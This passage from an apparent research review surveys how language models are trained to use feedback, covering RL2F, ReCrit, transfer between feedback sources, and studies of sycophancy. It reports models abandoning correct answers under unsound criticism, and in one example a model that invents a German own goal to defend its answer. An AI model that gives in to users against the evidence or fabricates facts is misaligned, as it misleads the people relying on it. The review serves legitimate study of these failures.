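| Script corrector from Tandon and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Repair training from Zheng and colleagues | – | Mixed, in training | – | – |
| Added weights from İşcan | – | – | No, in training | – |
| Simulated students from Do and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes |

RLEF has the strongest evidence that correctors use feedback on code. A corrector that gets worse when it receives irrelevant comments is also using feedback, but it should be rejecting those comments.

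Only the simulated students were reported to have been tested with feedback about a different error, and they were trained to imitate learners. Song and colleagues, for example, report no such test of their models. *DeFAb* (2026) describes a planned test of three models trained on verified revisions. Each model would revise the same kind of first proposal with and without a program's account of the proposal's consequences, under the same limits on calls and output.

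## Does training on one source of feedback carry over to another?

Developers train correctors on whatever feedback is easy to get, usually test results or comments from a model that has seen the answer. In use, the model may have to work from very different feedback, such as a user's one-line complaint. If the skill doesn't carry over, good results in training may be a poor predictor of how the model will respond to its users.

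### How well do untrained models use near-perfect feedback?

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much room there is for training to help. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and sometimes a full worked solution. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt, for up to ten rounds. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

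The researchers tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 as solvers, and compared each model's accuracy with the level it would reach if it acted on all the feedback. Even the best solver fell 15 to 25 points short of this level on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 3 to 8 points short on the science questions in GPQA.

The smaller shortfall is more surprising because each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that avoided the options already rejected would get every question right by its fourth attempt. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept choosing the same one or two options instead.

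With the explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 never fixed. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. Some cases are debatable, though. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The feedback could not name the right crop, so it advised the model to work out which crop had come first. The model answered wheat again, but the hint seems to have given it little reason to choose a different crop.

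The researchers tested four explanations for this resistance, and none held up:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Average probability of the words in the first answer | No significant correlation with final accuracy |
| Familiar subjects | Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the question | No consistent pattern |
| Long chains of reasoning | Expected number of steps | Minimal correlation |
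| Questions that are hard for every model | Overlap between the questions different models failed | Little overlap |

They also tried to force more variety. Adding randomness in each round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. They named training as the most promising next step.

### Training with a teacher that knows the answer

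Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained models specifically to use feedback, with a method called RL2F. A student model answers a problem and an automatic check marks the answer. If it is wrong, a teacher model comments and the student tries again. The teacher can be a copy of the student because it is given information the student lacks, such as a reference solution or the output of hidden tests. The researchers instructed the teacher not to reveal the solution, and their checks flagged a leak in only 0.3% of cases.

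The whole conversation earns a single reward:

- 1 if the student reaches a correct answer within the allowed number of turns
- 0 if it runs out of turns

The main control was single-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model makes one attempt at each problem and gets no comments from a teacher. If a model trained this way did as well as one trained with RL2F when both had a teacher at test time, the benefit of RL2F would come from practicing mathematics rather than from learning to use comments.

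Single-turn training did not work as well as RL2F. After training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) gave equally good first answers with either method, but the RL2F version pulled further ahead with each round of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also trained on a private set of harder problems. With RL2F, it almost caught up with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro over several rounds of feedback on HardMath2, a collection of graduate-level applied mathematics problems, while single-turn training improved it only slightly.

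The printed conversations suggest how training changed the model's responses to feedback. On one differential equation, the untrained Flash gave the same wrong formula three times despite two detailed hints, and skipped its reasoning entirely the last time. The trained version changed its approach after each hint and solved the problem. In another conversation, the teacher objected to a term in one of the trained model's equations. The model first judged the equation correct, then rescaled the variable, found that the term dropped out, and accepted the criticism, which is better than obeying it without checking. However, the researchers selected these examples, and the two versions received different hints because the teacher was responding to different attempts.

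### From mathematics to other tasks

Klissarov and colleagues next tested the mathematics-trained Flash on three other kinds of problem, again with a teacher that had privileged information:

| Task | Untrained | Single-turn training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
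| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

Single-turn training made no difference on average, which is good evidence that the model learned something besides mathematics from RL2F. Linguini accounts for two thirds of the average gain, but the other two scores rose too, by three to four points.

Ten further tasks had no teacher. In some of them, a program responds to each move, as when the word game Wordle marks the letters of a guess:

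| Task | Untrained | Single-turn training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
| Twenty Questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 |
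| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Aider (code editing) | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |

The paper gives averages of 46.92 for the untrained model, 46.54 after single-turn training and 51.65 after RL2F. The rows average about two points more in each column, but the gaps between columns are nearly the same. The first three tasks account for more than four fifths of RL2F's gain over the untrained model, and the other seven rose by about a point on average. Code editing scores fell after RL2F, but they fell much more after single-turn training.

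All these tests moved the model to a new subject. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) also changed what information the teacher had. They trained Gemma 3 on mathematics with a teacher that had the answer, then tested it on programming problems with a teacher that had only the output of public tests. The trained model used the teacher's comments better than the untrained model or one with single-turn training, and training on code also helped with mathematics. However, the student always read prose written by the teacher model, never the raw test output. All five researchers also worked on RL2F, and both studies trained Gemma 3 on Omni-MATH, so this is not an independent replication.

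A four-turn conversation takes more computation than one answer, so the benefit might have come from the extra text generated in training. To test this, a single-turn version was trained with four times as many attempts per problem. Its first answers were of similar quality, but it fell behind as the conversation continued.

Stronger teachers gave untrained students more useful comments at test time, but the teacher's strength made little difference in training. This is encouraging for transfer because it suggests that students learn more than how to follow one especially good teacher.

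The same study came closer to ordinary conversation with a simulated "lazy user", who reveals a problem one piece at a time. These are the shares of mathematics problems solved:

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Supervised training on successful conversations | 93.2% | 67.1% |
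| Reinforcement learning over conversations | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Training with corrections therefore also helped the model use messages that add information but no criticism. The model still lost 24 points when it received the problem in pieces.

To encourage questions, Cook and colleagues added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. When the student got a problem wrong in turn t, there was a 0.75ᵗ probability that they replaced its answer with a useful question, so most questions came early. After reinforcement learning, this version was over five times more likely to ask for clarification when it received a problem in pieces.

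### From a teacher's comments to self-correction

In an extra experiment, Klissarov and colleagues also used RL2F to train the student to predict the teacher's comments from the conversation, without the reference solution. This is similar to Song and colleagues' Feedback Modeling method. At test time, the student criticized its own answer and then revised it.

This greatly improved self-correction. Surprisingly, the model even outperformed one that received comments from the privileged teacher. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from accurate criticism keeps the model from going in circles when it criticizes itself. Another possible reason is that the teacher had to withhold the solution, while a model criticizing itself could work out and state the answer.

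It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether an automatic check stopped the loop at the first correct answer. If it did, part of the gain came from outside help in deciding when to stop, as in the early studies that Huang and colleagues criticized. Song and colleagues also found that their model improved when it criticized itself, which gives some support to this kind of transfer. In both cases, the model had been trained to predict critiques as well as to answer.

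### From self-correction to outside critiques

There is hardly any direct evidence on transfer in the other direction. SCoRe trains a model to revise after a neutral message, and no published experiment seems to have tested such a model with accurate critiques. Abbasloo and Cheng ran the closest test and found that SCoRe did not make models better at responding to opposing arguments.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer an indirect comparison in *RefineBench*. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The models could revise their answers four times, either with no feedback or with a list of the requirements they had missed. None of the models was trained specifically for this test.

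| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 20.9% | 19.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 16.0% | 17.4% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The gap between the last two columns overstates the value of criticism, because the feedback also disclosed the grading criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the full grading checklist without being told which items it had missed, so about 70% of its gain with feedback required only knowing the criteria. When models received only half the checklist, they fixed the listed items but still struggled with the rest.

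The most relevant comparison is between the two Qwen models. When they tried to correct themselves without feedback, the reasoning version improved slightly and the instruction-tuned version got worse, but with feedback the instruction-tuned version finished 12 points ahead. This is only a hint that self-correction and using feedback are separate skills, because the two models differ in many other ways and a limit on answer length may have hurt the reasoning version.

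*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, models produced almost three times as many phrases that signal a correction when a mistake came from outside as when it was in their own output. The study attributes this to training data, because the median example in ordinary fine-tuning collections contains no such phrases. Starting a model's next sentence with "But" or "However" led it to make some of the missing corrections, so the models had at least part of the ability but did not use it.

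However, models trained without critiques may still be able to use them. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on scores alone could use critiques to fix some persistent failures, even where the models' own reflection had not helped.

### From test results to expert comments

The best evidence against easy transfer comes from code. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,140 Python problems with nine combinations of compiler messages, test results and written comments. GPT-4o wrote the comments, either as a novice who mostly restated the error messages or as an expert who compared the model's program with a correct one and explained what to change. The expert's access to a correct program makes it a privileged teacher.

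Among the models was ReflectionCoder, a version of DeepSeek-Coder whose developers had trained it to revise code using compiler messages, full test results and novice comments. The table compares it with the original model, with up to ten rounds of feedback:

| Model | First program | Tests and novice comments | Expert comments, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion parameters | 41.6% | 56.6% | 85.4% |
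| ReflectionCoder, 33 billion | 41.6% | 57.2% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 35.2% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| ReflectionCoder, 6.7 billion | 37.4% | 50.4% | 79.1% |

ReflectionCoder's solve rate was about four points lower than the original model's at both sizes when the feedback was expert comments, which it had not seen in training. Han and colleagues conclude that training on one combination of feedback can reduce performance on others.

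But ReflectionCoder's training also did little to help the models use the kind of feedback it included. The smaller model gained 13.0 points from tests and novice comments, as much as the original model did, so its higher score came from better first programs. The larger one gained 15.6 points, compared with 15.0 for its original model. Because the models hardly improved at using this feedback, the results are a weak test of whether such a skill carries over to other feedback. They do show that training on revisions can make a model worse at using good advice.

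### Feedback from people

*Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), an early study, trained models to correct database queries from comments such as "use location name instead of location description", with a final test on comments from real people. Each human comment took about six minutes to collect, so the researchers trained another model to write similar comments. This simulator received both the wrong query and the right one, which makes it a privileged teacher.

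The researchers kept at most a fifth of the human comments and replaced the rest with simulated ones. The resulting corrector performed about as well on human feedback as one trained on the full human set. This is the clearest case of training on a model's comments carrying over to people's. However, the simulator had learned from human examples, the corrector still trained on some human comments, and feedback that names the right column is much simpler than feedback that explains a mistake in a proof.

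At Meta, people wrote the training feedback and were also the final users. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64,000 pairs of a reviewer's comment and the change an engineer made in response. Annotators checked 18,000 of the pairs, and a smaller model selected the other 46,000. On 206 test comments, the trained model produced exactly the engineer's change 68% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o.

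When Meta deployed the corrector, engineers applied its suggested change for 19.7% of the comments that called for one. The paper reports the improvement over GPT-4o as 9.2 points in one place and 6.6 in another. Some of this improvement probably came from also training the model on Meta's internal code. GPT-4o sometimes followed a comment correctly but used an outdated function.

Neither of these studies shows how a student trained with RL2F would respond to feedback from a person. RL2F's teacher could see the single correct answer and tried to guide the student toward it. In the comments that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted from real conversations, many users instead repeated or rephrased their request, asked for clarification, or pointed out a problem without explaining how to fix it. Only 48% of the critical comments contained advice that would apply to everyone who asked the same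 question.

### Which combinations have researchers tested?

The table adds results from earlier sections. "None found" means that no study of the combination turned up, though one may exist.

| Source in training | No outside feedback in the test | A model's comments in the test | Program output in the test | People's comments in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Helps (SCoRe) | No better with opposing arguments (SCoRe, retrained by Abbasloo and Cheng) | None found | None found |
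| Privileged teacher | Helps if the model also learns to predict critiques (Klissarov and colleagues) | Helps (Klissarov and colleagues; Cook and colleagues) | Mixed, in games and similar tasks (Klissarov and colleagues) | Helps, with some human comments in training (Yan and colleagues) |
| Program | Much worse than with error messages (*Goedel-Prover-V2*) | Slightly worse than no training (Han and colleagues) | Helps (RLEF) | None found |
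| People | Small gain for larger models (Saunders and colleagues) | None found | None found | Helps (Tandon and colleagues; Maddila and colleagues) |

Most of the evidence is on the diagonal, where training and testing use the same source of feedback. Only the row for privileged teachers has no empty cells, but it relies heavily on one group of researchers and on one older study of a narrow task. The empty cells in the last column matter most in practice, because many correctors learn from feedback given by programs, but many of their users are people.

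### Should we expect the skill to carry over?

Some of the skills needed to use feedback are the same whatever its source. A corrector has to work out which part of the draft a comment refers to, change that part, and keep the rest. It also has to abandon an answer that has failed, which untrained models often don't do. A model that learns to do this with a teacher's feedback should also be able to do it with a user's. Welleck and colleagues trained a small corrector on one generator's drafts, and it also worked on drafts from other generators, so what a corrector learns does not have to be specific to one model's mistakes.

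But a model can give up a failed answer without understanding the comment on it. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, discarding earlier answers raised accuracy without any change in how the solver read its feedback. Some of RL2F's gain could also come from abandoning failed answers, since a student that tries something new after every comment will earn more rewards than one that repeats itself. Giving the trained student comments on unrelated problems would help separate this effect from a better understanding of feedback, but Klissarov and colleagues report no such test.

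Some of the skill may be lost, however, because different sources draw attention to different errors. A test reports a wrong output, while a user may object to a missing explanation that no test would detect. Comments also differ in how much they leave to the corrector, and one trained on full diagnoses may do poorly when told only "this isn't right". Sources differ in reliability too. The *REFINER* corrector, which was trained on feedback from an oracle, did much worse with feedback from a trained critic.

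In RL2F, the teacher comments only after an automatic check has rejected the student's answer, so during training a comment always means that the student is wrong. Real users may also criticize correct answers. The student could learn to treat every criticism as justified and still do well in training. The reward never penalizes it for giving up a correct answer, because the conversation ends as soon as it gives one. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that greater openness to feedback might encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are mistaken, and leave the question to future work.

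## Does training to accept criticism make models give up correct answers?

The sycophancy that Klissarov and colleagues warn about also occurs in models not specially trained to accept criticism. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which invalid critiques misled ChatGPT on 22% to over 70% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the test. Training could make this worse if it rewards models only when they give in to criticism.

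### When obeying is always rewarded

Suppose a sound critique always concerns a wrong draft, an unsound one always concerns a right draft, and the reward is 1 for a right final answer:

| Critique | Model obeys | Model resists |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0 |
| Unsound | 0 | 1 |

If a share s of the critiques are sound, a model that obeys every critique earns an average reward of s, while a model that judges each critique and is right a share q of the time earns q. When every critique is sound, s is 1 and judging can't do better than obeying. Adding a few unsound critiques may not be enough to make judging the better strategy. If one in ten is unsound, obeying everything earns 0.9 on average, while a model whose judgments are right 80% of the time earns 0.8.

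Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested this with conversations in which two small models argued about trivia. They generated several replies at each turn and scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to. They then used DPO to train models to accept good corrections, to resist bad ones, or to do both in equal measure. In the test, half of the arguments were against a right answer and half were for one:

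| Training | 8B: keeps right answer | 8B: accepts correction | 70B: keeps right answer | 70B: accepts correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only to accept corrections lowered its score by 13 points when its first answer was right and raised it by five when its first answer was wrong. The same training made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter version, which already changed its answers under criticism almost three quarters of the time. The larger model's results varied a lot between training runs, so the 13-point drop is uncertain. The evidence is clearer from a second test, in which an adversary argued for false answers over several turns. The 70B model adopted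 those answers 60.8% of the time before this training, 85.8% after training only to accept corrections, and 22.7% after training both to accept and to resist them.

Training a model only to resist had the opposite problem, since the model could then reject correct answers. One question was who scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final besides Geoff Hurst. When another model correctly named Martin Peters, the resist-only model invented an own goal by a German player to defend its answer.

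For the 8B model trained on both, the probabilities it gave to the two competing answers predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or not. It seems to have learned to choose whichever answer it rates as more plausible. This helps on questions where it has partial knowledge, but probably not on those where it has none.

### ReCrit: a separate reward for each outcome

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, used reinforcement learning to train models to respond to feedback on science questions. The model answers, receives a message about its answer, and answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

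| First answer | Second answer | ReCrit reward | Final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 | 0 |

The message comes from a template that opposes the answer, supports it, or is a neutral request to verify it. If every message opposed the answer, the model could learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized. With all three types in the mix, the model can't reliably tell from the tone whether to change its answer.

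Averaged over tests of chemistry, biology and earth science, accuracy after feedback rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. The researchers added the parts of the method to the 9B model one at a time. Recoveries and harmful flips are shares of all questions:

| Version | Recoveries | Harmful flips | Accuracy after feedback |
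|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Final-answer reward | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward based on both answers | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| Different weights for the four outcomes | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| Separate finalization module | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

Rewarding only the final answer gained nothing here, because recoveries and harmful flips rose together. The size of ReCrit's advantage is a little surprising, since both rewards favor the same second answer for any given first answer. ReCrit differs mainly in penalizing a harmful flip, by about 1.5 times as much as it rewards a recovery. Xu and colleagues suggest that ReCrit works better because its rewards vary more between attempts at the same question, which gives the model more to learn from. But some of that variation comes from whether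 the first answer was right, which the second answer can't change, so this may not be the full explanation.

The penalty for keeping a wrong answer has to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 led the model to correct more wrong answers, but raising it to 0.4 sharply reduced these corrections and led the model to change more correct answers to wrong ones, probably because the larger penalty encouraged random answer changes.

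On the 4B model, the full system produced many more harmful flips than the untrained model, though recoveries outweighed them:

| Test | Recoveries | Harmful flips | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 1.0% → 16.5% | 1.5% → 6.0% | 53.0% → 61.0% |
| TRQA (biology) | 0% → 18.0% | 1.2% → 7.0% | 23.8% → 35.5% |
| EarthSE (earth science) | 0% → 22.8% | 1.6% → 3.6% | 37.6% → 58.0% |

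On TRQA, the trained system lost 29% of the answers it had first gotten right. Its overall accuracy still rose, but only because most of its first answers were wrong. A model that corrected wrong answers and lost right ones at the same rates would get worse if it started above about 45% accuracy.

The finalization module may have caused much of the increase. It is a second model of the same size that takes the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. In the 9B experiment, training lowered harmful flips from 2.68% to 1.68%, and the module then raised them to 4.58%. The module also accounts for 2.6 of the 10.2 points gained. The 4B model has no equivalent breakdown.

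ReCrit's feedback templates contain no knowledge of the task. In one chemistry problem, the model ranked several compounds by reactivity and put the top two in the wrong order. The feedback was only a request to verify its reasoning, and the model found the mistake itself. ReCrit therefore shows that a model can learn to recheck its answers under varying pressure, which is closer to self-correction than to using a critique.

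### Giving in without any training on criticism

Ordinary training for accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They trained it first on a larger model's solutions, then on its own correct solutions, and finally with DPO on pairs of its own right and wrong solutions. Accuracy rose from 31.0% after the first stage to 42.8% after the third.

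The researchers then replied to every answer with a fixed message, whether or not the answer was right. For comparison, they also had the model answer again from scratch:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers lost** | | | |
| After a neutral request to review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| After "wrong" | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| After a fresh attempt | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% |
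| **Wrong answers fixed** | | | |
| After "wrong" | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| After a fresh attempt | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.4% |

Some willingness to reconsider is reasonable, since people who say an answer is wrong are often right. But after the message, the model fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers, while starting over would have fixed 17%.

Compared with a neutral review, the message "wrong" lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third. The first and final models abandoned right answers at almost the same rate, but the final model had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. With the first model's rates, it would still have lost about 7.6 points. The change from the second stage to the third is more worrying, because the share of right answers lost rose by half.

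This happened although the DPO data contained no criticism. However, Aneesh and colleagues trained each version only once, and preference training doesn't always have this effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. On the benchmark that counts abandoned correct answers, sycophancy increased for one model and decreased for the other two.

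### Can a model resist pressure and still accept evidence?

Models can be trained to keep their answers when users push back, but this can also make them ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviors in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. If the model's answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure, and if the answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one.

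They trained four small models with DPO to resist pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in how often the model gave in to pressure (lower is better), and the second is the change in how often it updated on evidence (higher is better):

| Training | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | PopQA (obscure facts) | EX-FEVER (fact checking) | AQuA (algebra) |
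|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −26.6, +0.1 | −41.9, +9.6 | −32.9, −53.7 | −25.9, −18.3 |
| Update on evidence | +20.7, +7.8 | −26.4, +11.5 | +4.2, −12.5 | +11.7, +15.0 |
| Both | −20.8, +11.9 | −46.9, +13.5 | −26.4, +0.9 | +11.1, +7.3 |

On fact checking, training the model to resist pressure removed most of its ability to correct itself from a reference note. Training on both objectives solved that problem, but on algebra the model still gave in more often. Across four models and four datasets, joint training failed to improve both behaviors in seven of the 16 cases. Qwen3 was the hardest to improve, probably because it already rarely gave in.

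The two behaviors may be hard to separate because they depend on some of the same parts of the network. On TruthfulQA, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each behavior and found that 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, were in both sets.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Much of the difference between the models seems to come from Opus being less likely to change an answer whoever makes the suggestion, rather than from it being less sycophantic.

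The trade-off may partly depend on how much a model can write before answering. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, but not when replies could be longer. The experiment used models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also challenged their answers without giving any new information, so longer replies may not help as much when the criticism includes a false argument.

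### Comparing the remedies

The most direct support for mixing sound and unsound critiques comes from the 70B model trained by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues got less consistent results, perhaps because of how they built their mixture. Their pressure messages contained no evidence, and the evidence in their other messages was always true, so a model could tell the two kinds apart without judging the evidence. In the trivia conversations, both sides gave arguments. Unsound critiques are probably most useful in training when they look like sound ones.

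A corrector trained only on critiques that pass a filter like Jin and colleagues' would get no practice at rejecting bad ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) has the reverse problem. In its training on user challenges, the model's first answer is always correct, so resisting is always right.

Outcome-specific rewards can't make up for cases missing from training. In RL2F, a penalty for changing correct answers to wrong ones would have no effect unless developers first let the teacher criticize some correct answers. Developers also need to know which answers are correct, which is difficult for essays or advice.

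Asking the model to check a critique before applying it is the easiest remedy, but it has the weakest evidence. In *Room to Reconsider*, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but replies were limited to 96 tokens, which left little room for checking. Training might work better than an instruction. *Double-Checker* (2025) trains a model to critique its own answer and revise it only if it judges the answer incorrect. But the critique is the model's own, and Abbasloo and Cheng found that training a model to judge its own answer did not help it decide when to accept a challenger's argument.

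To check a criticism, a model also needs to know what the supposed error is. In Chang and Geng (2026), *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its wrong answers to questions about cause and effect when told only that they were wrong, and 77.6% when a critique also identified the flaw in its reasoning. Forceful critiques made two weaker models perform worse overall, so a detailed critique may be less useful to a model that can't judge whether the critique is right.
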